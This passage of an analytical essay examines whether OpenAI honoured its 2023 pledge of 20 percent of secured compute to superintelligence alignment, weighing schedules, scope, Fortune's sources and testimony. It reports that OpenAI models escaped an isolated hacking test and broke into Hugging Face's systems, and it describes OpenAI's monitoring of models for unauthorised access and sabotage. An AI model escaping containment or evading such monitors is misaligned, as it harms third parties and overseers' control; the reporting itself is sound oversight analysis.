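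This is a good argument about the total, but it does not prove that the full 20 units were due on the first day. Some of the baseline compute had probably not arrived yet. If OpenAI had 60 units running in July 2023 and 40 on order, handing over 20 at once would have taken a third of its running compute. Even on the generous reading, OpenAI could reasonably have started gradually, perhaps over several quarters as the new chips came in.

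The announcement's use of the present tense suggests that OpenAI would start providing the compute early. In one sentence of the introduction, OpenAI wrote that "we're starting a new team" and that it was "dedicating" the compute. The team began work straight away, so a reader would expect some of the compute to arrive straight away too. This is weak evidence by itself, because companies also announce distant plans in the present tense.

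### The case for early or even delivery

OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the problem and the same four years to dedicate the compute. Compute received just before the deadline would be of little help in meeting it. Leike told Filan that large training runs usually take a few months, so researchers would need the chips well before the end even if they already knew exactly what to run.

Leike's milestones called for the team to settle on its techniques by mid-2025, after which he hoped the overwhelming majority of the work would be engineering. The hardest research questions therefore fell in the first two years, which makes those years look especially important. The back-loaded schedule provides 3 unit-years in that period, compared with 10 at 5 percent a year and 40 at 20 percent a year.

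The team was also growing, and Leike expected it to reach perhaps 30 people by the end of 2023. OpenAI was recruiting machine learning specialists, who mostly train and test models and so need chips when they start work.

Several of the team's projects could have used a lot of compute before anyone had built an automated researcher. One was automated interpretability, in which one model tries to explain the inner workings of another. Leike's group had already used GPT-4 to write explanations for individual neurons, the small computing elements inside a model, throughout the much older GPT-2. Leike told Wiblin that if the team had a method that worked on a whole network, it could use a lot of compute running that method on the biggest model.

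Another idea was to train two models by different methods and have them check each other's answers, which requires two training runs instead of one. The team also planned to try every available method of scalable oversight and compare them. These projects might not have used 20 units. But according to Kahn's source, a lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas, so the team evidently could have used more than it had.

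Finally, research on controlling a dangerous system has to be done before the system exists. Leike said he would love to have solved the problem before anyone needed the solution, ideally "far in advance". He also thought superintelligence might arrive in less than four years, in which case the team would have to change its plan. Compute that OpenAI was saving for the fourth year might then come too late, so delivering it early was safer.

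All this suggests that the team was due a substantial amount of compute from the start, but not necessarily the full 20 units. Leike admitted that the team still had a lot of work to do on how to use the compute well, and he did not want to waste it. If OpenAI had set aside 20,000 H100s for the problem in August 2023, many of them might have sat idle.

### The case for late delivery

The best evidence that the compute was due late in the four years is the order of steps in OpenAI's plan, which called for "vast amounts of compute" only once the automated researcher existed. On Leike's timetable, that system would be mostly finished by mid-2026, leaving the fourth year for running it at scale. The back-loaded schedule provides three quarters of its compute in that year.

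This order makes sense because people have to think of the experiments and interpret the results until the automated researcher exists. A team of 30 can therefore use only a limited number of chips well. Once software can do nearly all of those tasks, extra chips can run more automated researchers as well as more experiments. Leike thought automating 99 or 99.9 percent of the tasks could multiply the team's output a hundredfold or more.

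Delivering the compute late would also have taken a smaller share of OpenAI's capacity. Suppose again that its capacity doubles every year from 100 units. Giving up 15 units would take between 7.5 and 15 percent of its capacity in the first year, but less than 2 percent in the fourth. OpenAI would therefore have had good reason to wait if it wanted both to keep its promise and to train competitive models.

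However, the same figures weaken the argument. If the plan needed vast amounts of compute in its last stage, less than 2 percent of the company's capacity would hardly have been enough. Needing more compute later also doesn't mean that OpenAI should have provided less at the beginning. It could have supplied 20 units throughout and added more once the automated researcher worked.

The back-loaded schedule also assumes that the automated researcher would be ready on time, which Leike did not promise. His team had tried using GPT-4 for alignment research and found it not smart enough to be very useful, and he said the project might take longer if better models were slow to arrive. Such a delay would remove the main reason for holding back the compute until the fourth year, or at least push it past the end of the pledge.

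The New Yorker reported, and Tech Brew repeated, that the team got about 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute. That share matches the early years of the back-loaded schedule, but the team could also have ended up with it without any schedule, because the company gave priority to other work.

### The 2027 end date as an argument

Stein-Perlman, the critic who had accused OpenAI of letting people misunderstand the 20 percent, pointed out that the commitment, read literally, may not have required OpenAI to give any compute to safety until 2027. Until 5 July 2027, OpenAI can say it still has time to deliver.

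How much this helps OpenAI depends on the total. In the example where its capacity reaches 1,600 units in July 2027, it could deliver all 20 unit-years in the final month by running 240 units, about 15 percent of its machines. Delivering 80 unit-years in a month would take 960 units, or roughly 60 percent, which would seriously disrupt the rest of the company, so in practice OpenAI would have to start sooner.

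Going by the wording alone, Stein-Perlman is probably right if the pledge was for a fixed total, but less clearly right if it was for a share of capacity throughout the period. In that case, OpenAI could not undo a month in which it failed to provide the share. Extra chips later could make up the lost unit-years, but researchers would still have gone without the compute while planning and running their early experiments.

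Even if the pledge was for a fixed total, delivering the compute in the last month would defeat its purpose, because OpenAI offered the compute to solve a problem by the same deadline. That purpose would still allow most of the compute to arrive during the fourth year, which began in July 2026.

A more practical objection to relying on the end date is that researchers cannot rely on a promise with no interim plan. A researcher in late 2023 might want to run an experiment that needs 5 units for six months, or 2.5 unit-years. At 20 percent a year, this would use an eighth of the annual supply, and she could probably go ahead. At 5 percent a year, it would use half, so her colleagues would have to agree to put off other work. On the back-loaded schedule, it would exceed the whole annual supply in each of the first three years, so she would have to wait until July 2026.

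She could plan for any of these if she knew which one applied, but according to Kahn's source, the team did not know. She might design a small experiment and later find that she could have run a large one, or spend months preparing a large one and then fail to get the chips. Without dates, the 20 percent pledge gave the team much less of the assurance that Leike had described.

Stein-Perlman accepted a version of this objection. He thought OpenAI had violated the spirit of the commitment by giving the team neither compute nor a plan for when it would get some, even if the literal wording allowed the delay.

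A rigid schedule would have been a mistake in July 2023, because Leike could not yet say how much compute the work would need, and that depended on research that had barely begun. But OpenAI could have kept most of its flexibility and still given the team something to plan with. It could have set a minimum for each of the first few of the 16 quarterly budgets in the four-year period, or named the date or research milestone at which the large allocation would begin.

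OpenAI is not known to have published anything of the kind since. The "multi-year period" in its reply to the senators was vaguer than the four years in the announcement.

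## Was the compute for one team or for all safety work?

The pledged compute was most likely for superintelligence alignment, whichever teams at OpenAI worked on it. In 2024 the company told senators that it was for safety work of every kind, which is a much easier promise to keep. OpenAI was right that it had not pledged the compute to the Superalignment team alone, but its 2023 announcement gives little support to the claim that the pledge covered all safety work.

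### Three possible recipients

The pledge could have covered only the Superalignment team's research, all of OpenAI's work on superintelligence alignment, or all of its safety work. Each of these includes the one before it, so compute that went to the team counts towards the pledge under any reading. Compute used to make ChatGPT refuse dangerous requests counts only if the pledge covered all safety work.

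Suppose that the baseline was 100 units, so that OpenAI owed 20. Suppose also that in one year the Superalignment team used 2 units, other teams used 3 on superintelligence alignment, and the rest of OpenAI's safety work used 15. These figures are invented, but they show how much depends on the recipient:

| Who the pledge was for | Units that count | Share of the 20 owed |
|---|---|---|
| The Superalignment team | 2 | 10% |
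| Superintelligence alignment, by any team | 5 | 25% |
| All safety work at OpenAI | 20 | 100% |

OpenAI would have kept its promise in full that year or missed nearly all of it, without moving a single chip.

Counting all safety work also includes compute that OpenAI was already using before the pledge. Leike said that 20 percent was much more than three times what the company had been investing in alignment, so a pledge for alignment required a lot of new compute. He gave no such comparison for safety work as a whole. If that work already used 12 of the 100 units in July 2023, OpenAI would have needed only 8 more to reach 20.

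### The exchange with the senators

Senators Brian Schatz, Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch, Mark Warner and Angus King sent Altman twelve questions on 22 July 2024 and asked for answers by 13 August (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). Many were about staff contracts, cybersecurity and outside testing. The first was about the pledge, which the senators described as a commitment to "research on AI safety". In a footnote, they cited the 2023 announcement and Kahn's report that the team never got the compute.

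The senators had replaced "superintelligence alignment" with the broader "AI safety" before OpenAI answered. They also made it easy for the company to avoid giving a number, because they asked for the actual percentage only if OpenAI did not plan to honour the commitment. If it did, they asked what steps it was taking.

Kwon replied on 31 July that OpenAI continued to uphold the commitment. He added that it "was always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company" and "not just to a specific team". His three sentences on the subject listed no steps, amounts or teams.

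Altman posted much the same message the next day. Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access to its next* (2024) quotes him as writing that, "as we said last july", the company was committed to allocating at least 20 percent of "the computing resources" to safety efforts "across the entire company".

Kwon's claim was about what OpenAI had intended, which outsiders can't easily check because the evidence would be in private messages or people's memories. Altman's was about what OpenAI had said, which anyone can compare with the announcement. OpenAI had not described the pledge as covering safety efforts across the entire company. Altman may have meant only that OpenAI had announced a 20 percent commitment the previous July, but a reader who had not seen the announcement would have taken his whole sentence as a summary of it.

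### How the wording changed

| | OpenAI, July 2023 | Kwon, 31 July 2024 | Altman, 1 August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much | "20%" | "at least 20 percent" | "at least 20%" |
| Of what | "the compute we've secured to date" | "the computing resources we had secured" | "the computing resources" |
| For what | "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" | "AI safety" | "safety efforts" |
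| By whom | A new team, with "many teams" expected to contribute | "across our company" | "across the entire company" |
| When | "over the next four years" | "over a multi-year period" | Not stated |

Some of these changes made the promise sound bigger. "At least" added little to the commitment, since the original wording already allowed OpenAI to give more than 20 percent. Altman also left out "secured", so his 20 percent sounds like a share of all the company's compute in 2024, although the pledge covered only a fixed amount set in July 2023.

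Press reports also omitted the baseline. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI remained committed to allocating at least 20 percent of "its compute resources" to safety research. BNN Bloomberg described Kwon's letter as a promise of 20 percent of the company's computing resources, though Kwon had kept the words "had secured".

Other changes made the promise easier to keep or harder to check. Kwon replaced the four years with a vaguer "multi-year period", and Altman mentioned no period.

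The change of purpose matters most. The senators had asked about research, and Kwon mentioned OpenAI's "safety research agenda". But he and Altman both said the commitment covered "safety efforts", which could include more than research. For example, a filter that screens ChatGPT conversations for dangerous requests is a safety effort, and it uses compute every time it runs. VentureBeat and BNN Bloomberg still reported a promise about research, so their readers would have thought that OpenAI was promising more compute than it was, and for a narrower purpose than it had described.

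### Does the announcement support OpenAI's account?

Kwon was right that the pledge was not just for one team, since both the longer version of the pledge and Leike's interview with Wiblin allowed for other teams. The phrase "this effort" in the introduction points more towards the new team, but the longer version is the better guide here because it is more specific about the purpose.

OpenAI pledged its compute to a particular problem. Many teams would work on that problem, but that doesn't mean the compute was for all safety work. Similarly, if a city promises money for cycle lanes and expects several departments to help build them, it hasn't promised the money to the transport department, but it still can't spend the money on repairing motorways and say that it has kept its promise.

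OpenAI's announcement also described the new team's work as "in addition to" its other safety work. That sentence did not mention compute, but it was the obvious place to say so if the company meant the 20 percent to cover risks such as misuse and bias as well. Leike made much the same distinction in his interviews.

The best evidence for OpenAI's account is the end of the longer version, where it wrote that the many teams would contribute "from developing new methods to scaling them up to deployment". Deployment means putting a model into use, and the people who do that are mostly product and engineering staff. Some of their work also serves both current products and superalignment. A method for detecting when ChatGPT misleads a user might later help detect deception by a much smarter system, and OpenAI could reasonably count at least part of the compute for such work towards the pledge.

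However, the methods in that phrase are for aligning superintelligence. The phrase is therefore a reason to count work that overlaps with that problem, even when a product team does it, but not work on bias or disinformation that would be the same if nobody expected superintelligence.

Kwon's word "always" is also hard to support. Someone senior at OpenAI may have had all safety work in mind from the beginning, but no 2023 statement saying so has come to light, and Leike, who helped write the announcement, described something narrower. OpenAI gave its wider account after it had disbanded the team and after Kahn had reported that the team never received its share, by which time it was also the most convenient account for the company. Even if Kwon described the intention correctly, OpenAI had not made it public, and people normally judge a public promise by what a reasonable reader would expect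 from its wording.

#### Stein-Perlman's charge and his correction

Stein-Perlman, who had also criticised OpenAI over the baseline and the schedule, at first called the company's reply "straightforward gaslighting". He quoted the announcement's introduction and wrote that, as far as he knew, everyone, including people at OpenAI, had understood the compute to be for Superalignment. He admitted that he had not found the company or its leaders saying this very explicitly.

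He later corrected himself, quoting the longer version of the pledge. He wrote that the commitment was for superintelligence alignment, not for the Superalignment team. He still thought it excluded much of OpenAI's safety work. His examples were the work of the post-training team, which turns a newly trained model into a usable product, and the near-term work of the safety systems and preparedness groups. Safety systems deals with the safety of models in use, and preparedness tests models for dangerous capabilities.

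His correction is right, and part of the original confusion comes from the word "superalignment". OpenAI used it as the name of the team, but it can also refer to the problem, so "compute for superalignment" can mean either. Stein-Perlman's first complaint is wrong if he meant that OpenAI denied promising compute to the team, but mostly right if he meant that OpenAI had replaced the problem with something broader. Even then, "gaslighting" is too strong a word for a reply that was partly accurate.

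Stein-Perlman added that OpenAI had failed to give the team the promised fraction, "and not because it was needed for non-Superalignment safety stuff". The wider reading helps OpenAI only if the compute that the team didn't get went to other safety work, and not to something such as training the next product. Stein-Perlman gave no source for the claim, and neither Kwon nor Altman gave figures to check it against.

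### What "safety efforts" could include

Neither Kwon nor Altman defined "safety efforts", and the term can cover many kinds of work. In their letter about safety, the senators asked how OpenAI stopped foreign adversaries from stealing its models, whether it would enforce contracts that barred former employees from criticising it, and how it monitored products after release, a task that uses a lot of compute.

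OpenAI gave an idea of how much in August 2026. Constantin's *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026) recounts that, the month before, OpenAI's models had escaped from an isolated test of their hacking skills and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new system for watching the company's most capable models while they use tools, for example to run code.

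The system's detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the word or piece of a word it generates at each step. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute to examine the model's actions and reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or sabotage. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts OpenAI's staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

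OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference (running a model rather than training it) being monitored. The share varied substantially between workloads. According to Constantin, OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the monitoring.

The match with the 20 percent pledged in 2023 does not show that the two figures are linked. OpenAI pledged a share of a fixed stock of compute, while the compute needed for monitoring rises and falls with the amount of activity that OpenAI monitors. If its engineers had built detectors that used less compute, the figure might have been 10 percent. OpenAI did not mention the pledge in its August post.

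Monitoring could nevertheless use up the whole pledge if all safety work counted. If OpenAI monitored inference running on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, the monitoring would take another 20,000, which is about the size of the pledge on the estimate given earlier. Epoch AI put OpenAI's total compute at the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, so the monitored inference would be only about 6 percent of that. With that much monitoring, OpenAI could give no chips to research on superintelligence alignment and still claim to be providing the promised amount.

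OpenAI did not say how much compute it monitors, and the size of the pledge is uncertain by a factor of two. If the pledge was 40,000 H100s, the 6 percent would be 12 percent. Monitoring on this scale also began late in the pledge's four years, so it could not by itself account for the compute OpenAI provided in 2023 or 2024.

It is less clear whether monitoring counts as superintelligence alignment. OpenAI listed monitoring, alignment and security as three separate safeguards in the same post, which suggests that monitoring does not count. But the Superalignment team had planned to use AI systems to supervise other AI systems, and OpenAI expected other teams to scale the team's methods up to deployment. A fair compromise might be to count the compute used to invent and test new kinds of monitoring, but not the compute used to run monitors on everyday work, since OpenAI now needs that to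 operate its current models.

Leike's distinction between present and future problems has also become harder to apply. By August 2026, OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems, and OpenAI wrote that deception and unauthorised access would create increasingly serious risk. More of its everyday safety work therefore deals with the kind of problem the Superalignment team was preparing for. This helps OpenAI's case for counting some of its recent safety work toward the pledge. It helps less with work from the team's ten months, when Leike could still tell the two kinds apart.

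### What OpenAI has disclosed since

OpenAI could answer much of the senators' question by publishing the share of its compute that goes to safety and listing what that share includes. Kwon and Altman gave no such figure in 2024. In the August 2026 post, OpenAI gave the cost of monitoring and said it was continuing to "invest aggressively in alignment research", but did not say what share of its compute this investment took. It also said it was moving safety and alignment work into its newly secured computing environments before other work, which is some evidence of priority but doesn't show how many chips the work received.

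On 30 November 2026, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement by Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. They proposed limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence should become, and wrote that developers should have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold of capability. They did not mention the compute that OpenAI had pledged to the same problem three years earlier, though this was another natural occasion to do so.

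They did, however, announce that OpenAI was publishing its progress in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, despite the "competitive sensitivity" of the data. A company might want to hide the share of its compute that goes to safety because rivals could use it to work out how much compute goes to products. That excuse is weaker once the company has published sensitive data about how capable its models are.

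There is one sign that OpenAI may have kept repeating the pledge. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' policies, recorded an OpenAI safety page on 12 May 2026. According to its *Superalignment Research Commitment*, OpenAI wrote there that it had established a Superalignment team and was "committing 20% of our compute to solving" the problem of superintelligence alignment.

This record is unconfirmed, and its wording suggests an old page that nobody had updated, since OpenAI had disbanded the team two years before. It is not good evidence of a new promise in 2026 of 20 percent of the company's compute. If the record is accurate, OpenAI was still telling visitors that the compute was for superintelligence alignment long after it had told the senators it was for safety efforts in general.

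#### Outside assessors

In late 2026 OpenAI agreed to let outside researchers examine some of its safety work from inside the company, but none of them is assigned to check the pledge. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors.

Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and whether the company would notice. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. The remaining assessment, a six-week pilot according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, covers the tests OpenAI uses to detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

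ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's examples of what the assessors may see. The examples include source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of models, as well as discussions with staff, but not compute budgets. The list may not be complete, but an assessor would not need the budgets for any of the four tasks.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but pointed out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He also argued that they fell well short of Altman's promise in September to give assessors the same access as employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) similarly complains that OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo can speak to. Mother Jones is not neutral,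 because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but its description of the limits matches the terms that thezvi quotes.

These limits would matter even if an assessor learned something about the pledge. If an OpenAI researcher told Apollo how much compute alignment teams had received since 2023, the terms thezvi quotes would bar Apollo from publishing the figure unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions.

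To check the pledge properly, an assessor would need the July 2023 baseline and the quarterly compute budgets since then. OpenAI would also have to say which projects it counts as "safety efforts", so that the assessor could separate superintelligence alignment from the rest. This could still happen before the four years end in July 2027. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, but so far they plan for Transluce to study more models and how test results affect release decisions, rather than how OpenAI divides its compute.

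## How much compute did the team receive?

The Superalignment team probably received at most a few percent of the baseline, instead of the 20 percent OpenAI had pledged. About six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never came close to 20 percent, and the New Yorker later put its share at 1 to 2 percent. OpenAI has not released the team's budget, so the exact amount is uncertain.

### What Fortune's sources said

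Kahn published his investigation in Fortune on 21 May 2024, four days after the news that OpenAI had dissolved the team. His sources, all anonymous, agreed that the team's total compute budget had never approached the promised share. He described them as familiar with the team's work, which could mean that they were on the team or dealt with it from elsewhere in the company.

The compute the team did receive came through its regular quarterly allocation, which suggests that OpenAI never set aside a separate pool of chips for the pledge. The sources also said that Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough political capital to argue successfully for its compute. The team would not have needed a powerful advocate if OpenAI had reserved a fifth of the baseline for it.

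The team could also ask for flex compute between budget meetings. Suppose the team has 2 units for a 13-week quarter, and in the third week a researcher thinks of an experiment that needs 5 units for six weeks. The experiment would take 15 weeks on the team's 2 units, even if everyone else stopped work, so she asks for 5 units of flex compute. If the answer is no, she can shrink the experiment or argue for a bigger budget at the next meeting, ten weeks later.

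According to Kahn's sources, OpenAI routinely refused the team's requests for compute. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's vice president of research, told the team about the refusals. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and others took part in the decisions. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

The claim about flex compute is less informative than the claim about the team's total budget. Kahn does not report how many requests the team made, how large they were, or how often OpenAI refused other teams. OpenAI may have refused most requests from every team, in which case the refusals would show only that chips were scarce. Scarcity is a weaker excuse for the low total, because OpenAI knew when it made the pledge that other teams would want the same chips.

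The account of who made the decisions may also be partly second-hand. The team heard the refusals from McGrew himself, but Kahn does not explain how his sources knew that Murati was involved.

### Whether access got worse after November 2023

Five of the sources told Kahn that the team's problems with compute worsened after the board removed Altman and OpenAI brought him back. One source disputed this and said the problems had been there from the start.

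All the sources agreed that the team had never received close to 20 percent of OpenAI's compute, so there must have been some shortage before the November 2023 crisis. They disagreed mainly about how much difference the crisis made.

The likely cause depends on when the shortage became severe. If the team's access collapsed after the crisis, the obvious explanation is that it had lost Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman and no longer directed its work. If the shortage was just as severe in the summer, OpenAI was failing to give the team a large share even while Sutskever was chief scientist and a board member.

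The board removed Altman about four and a half months after the pledge, which left very little time to tell how much compute the team was getting. If OpenAI's quarters follow the calendar, it had probably already set its July to September budget when it announced the team, so the October to December budget would have been the only one it drew up between the pledge and his removal.

The team was also still hiring in those months, and Leike said in August 2023 that none of its methods was ready to run at scale. As the team grew and its projects matured, the same allocation would have met less of its need for compute. The five sources could therefore be right that the problems got worse even if OpenAI never cut the allocation.

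The team's last weeks are also a poor guide to how much compute it received. On 17 May 2024 OpenAI said it had begun folding the team's work into its other research "weeks ago", according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). OpenAI may therefore have already been winding up the team when it refused some of the final requests for compute, though that would not explain a shortage dating from 2023.

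### Anonymity, grievances and exit agreements

Kahn writes that his sources feared losing their jobs, their vested equity (the stake in the company they had already earned), or both. So some of them probably still worked at OpenAI when they spoke to him.

Former OpenAI employees had good reason to be afraid of criticising the company. To keep their vested equity, they had to sign an exit agreement promising not to, and OpenAI could take the equity back if they broke that promise or even acknowledged that the clause existed. After Vox reported these terms, Altman wrote that he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and was changing the paperwork.

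These terms make the anonymity easier to excuse, since even someone with a well-founded complaint would have had a strong reason to hide their name. They also skewed the public record, because a former employee could praise OpenAI openly but risked a lot of money by criticising it. A lack of named complaints about compute would therefore not show that the team had enough.

Kahn's sources may also have had grievances, though nobody outside Fortune can tell whether any of them did. OpenAI had just disbanded the team and told its remaining members that it was reassigning them. Fortune noted that other safety researchers had left in the preceding months, including William Saunders and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI reportedly fired for leaking information.

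A source who was angry with OpenAI might well exaggerate how often it refused requests, or forget the ones it approved. Anger less convincingly explains the claim about the team's total compute, because OpenAI could easily have disproved it. The company may have wanted to keep secret how many chips it had, but it could have denied the claim without giving any numbers. Its silence makes the sources' account somewhat more believable, though it is not an admission.

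The six sources may not be independent, however. The team was small, so if McGrew turned down a large request, its members would probably all have heard about it from the same person, and several of them could then have repeated that information to Kahn. Their disagreement about November 2023 is mild evidence that they hadn't agreed on a story beforehand, because they would probably have settled that point too.

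### Leike's resignation thread

Leike is the most important witness to have spoken under his own name, since he led the team and must have known its budget. In his thread of 17 May 2024 explaining his resignation, he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" over the previous few months. He added, "Sometimes we were struggling for compute" (CNN, 2024).

He did not mention the 20 percent in the thread, or say how much compute the team had, how much it had asked for, or who had refused it. On their own, his words would also fit a team that had received its full share and wanted more, because he had said the previous summer that it might need more than 20 percent. His word "sometimes" also suggests a milder problem than the routine refusals Kahn's sources described.

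Several writers nevertheless connected the thread with the pledge. The Decoder put Leike's complaint next to the promise of 20 percent and concluded that OpenAI had "apparently" not kept it, a reasonable inference that was worded as one. thezvi, in *OpenAI*, listed the company's "public explicit compute commitments dishonored" among the things that Leike had said, although Leike had not made that accusation.

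Kahn's sources made that accusation four days after the thread, so both writers had guessed well. But the thread does not confirm the accusation on the record. It shows that the team was short of compute at times in the months before May 2024. That is consistent with what the sources said, but it does not establish how large the gap was.

Sutskever's farewell message was much warmer. He said he expected the company's AGI to be "both safe and beneficial", as Goldman and Kahn reported. This is weak evidence that the team had been well supplied with compute, because people tend to be polite in farewell messages and, according to Kahn's sources, Sutskever had not had access to the team's work since the previous November.

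Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Vox that he had "gradually lost trust" in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly. His complaint supports Leike's broader criticism of OpenAI's attitude to safety, but it does not show how much compute the team received. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported a former researcher's claim that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left by August.

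### Altman and Brockman's reply

According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), Altman and Brockman answered Leike in a joint post on Saturday 18 May. In *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*, Brockman, posting for both of them, began by thanking Leike and saying they wanted to explain their overall strategy. They credited OpenAI with raising awareness of the risks and opportunities of AGI, calling early for international governance, and helping to pioneer the assessment of catastrophic risks.

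They then wrote that the future would be harder than the past and that OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work as each new model raised the stakes. They said this would require rigorous testing, world-class security and "a very tight feedback loop". Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2024), a blog that reproduced the end of the post, quotes them saying that there was "no proven playbook" for the path to AGI and that empirical understanding could help.

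In these passages, Altman and Brockman defended OpenAI's general approach to safety but did not address Leike's specific complaint that his team had struggled for compute. As chief executive and president, they were well placed to rebut it if it was wrong.

The reply may still help to explain why the team received so little. Kahn understood it to mean that OpenAI would emphasise testing the models it was developing much more than theoretical work to make future ones safe. Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* interpreted the reply's final paragraph in much the same way. If OpenAI's leaders already thought this way in 2023, they would have had a reason to give more chips to safety work on current models.

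This is only a guess about their motives, and the contrast between testing and theory is misleading. The Superalignment team was working on a future problem, but largely by training models and running experiments on them, such as the one it published in December 2023. A purely theoretical team would have needed much less compute.

### Testimony in Musk v. OpenAI

In 2026, several of the people involved testified under oath in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, who cofounded OpenAI and later started the rival company xAI. Musk accused OpenAI and Altman of betraying OpenAI's mission as a charity. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, that spring.

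Sutskever testified that the Superalignment team was doing "the most important work for the long term", as Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported, but this does not show how much compute OpenAI gave the team. In an earlier deposition, on 1 October 2025, he said he left the company because he "had a big new vision". According to Calcalist, he thought this vision was more suitable for a new company, and he went on to found Safe Superintelligence. In that answer, he did not present his departure as a protest over compute.

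Sutskever also told the court that he had considered acting to remove Altman for at least a year before the board's vote. He had discussed it with Murati "for a long time", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

According to Kahn's sources, Murati was among the people who turned down the team's requests for compute. She had apparently been talking to Sutskever about removing Altman well before the crisis, which makes it less likely that the refusals were Altman's allies punishing the team for Sutskever's vote. She may have thought that other projects needed the chips more.

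Murati's video testimony, played in court, could have cleared this up, but the exchange that *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) describes was about another safety dispute. Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no". The allegation is serious, but it concerns how OpenAI released its models and does not show how the company divided its compute.

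Rosie Campbell, who had worked on a separate team that studied the risks of AGI, agreed under cross-examination that OpenAI needed computing power to develop commercial products, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Piedmont Exedra's account of her testimony does not mention any question about the 20 percent. It also places the end of the Superalignment team in late 2024, about half a year too late, so it is not a good source on the team's history, whether the mistake was hers or the reporter's.

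The trial in Musk's lawsuit was unlikely to settle how much compute the team received. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers warned the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). The jury then found that Musk had filed too late, so it gave no verdict on the merits, AM 870 The Answer reported.

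### The figure of 1 to 2 percent

The most specific figure comes from the New Yorker's April 2026 investigation of OpenAI. The team got only around 1 to 2 percent, and on the oldest hardware, according to a summary of the investigation in Tech Brew, a technology newsletter.

Tech Brew does not specify what the percentage is a share of. It could be the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 or the larger amount it had when it disbanded the team. It could also be a share of the number of chips, which would overstate the team's share of computing power if the team's chips were older than average.

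The table compares these possibilities, using the earlier estimates that the baseline was equivalent to about 100,000 H100s and that OpenAI had about twice that much compute by mid-2024. The last row assumes an invented mix in which half of the chips in the baseline were H100s and half were A100s, each with a third of an H100's computing power. It also assumes that the team had only A100s.

| 1 to 2 percent of what | Team's compute in H100s | Share of the 20 percent |
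|---|---|---|
| Computing power secured by July 2023 | 1,000 to 2,000 | 5 to 10% |
| Computing power in mid-2024 | 2,000 to 4,000 | 10 to 20% |
| Number of chips secured by July 2023 | 500 to 1,000 | 2.5 to 5% |

On any of these readings, the team had at most a fifth of the pledged amount, which was 20 percent of the baseline. The baseline estimate could be wrong by a factor of two, but this hardly matters for the first row, because the team's compute and the pledged amount would change in proportion. The New Yorker's figure would have to be too low by a factor of at least five for the team to have reached 20 percent of the baseline.

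In the worked example with a baseline of 100 units, a team with 1 to 2 units would have used 0.9 to 1.7 unit-years from the announcement to 17 May 2024. This assumes its share stayed the same, which is doubtful because Kahn's sources disagree.

Even 1,000 to 2,000 H100s would have cost about $26 million to $53 million a year at the 2023 rent of $3 an hour each, or $1 million to $2 million for each of the team's roughly 25 members. Older chips would have been cheaper. A team with this much compute could run many experiments and publish papers, so its research output does not disprove the figure. But the full 20,000 H100s would have cost more than $500 million a year, and some of the team's plans depended on compute on that scale.

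It is unclear where the New Yorker got the figure. Tech Brew writes that the magazine drew on memos compiled by Sutskever and on more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, who once led safety work at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic. Amodei left OpenAI years before the pledge, so the notes he took there cannot be the source. Sutskever prepared a document about Altman for the board that voted to remove him in November 2023. The team was four months old at the time of the vote, so any figure in that document would not cover most of the team's existence.

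The magazine may instead have got the figure from people who knew the team's budget, possibly including some of Kahn's sources. One of those sources had already mentioned "1% or 2%" in 2024, in describing how OpenAI might spread the compute over four years, and may have had the team's actual share in mind. The two reports are therefore consistent, but the second may not be independent of the first.

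Tech Brew includes no response from OpenAI to the figure. It does quote an OpenAI representative as saying, "That's not, like, a thing", but the representative was answering a question about whether the magazine could speak to researchers working on existential safety. Altman told the magazine that OpenAI would still "run safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", which is too vague to confirm or contradict anything about the team's compute.

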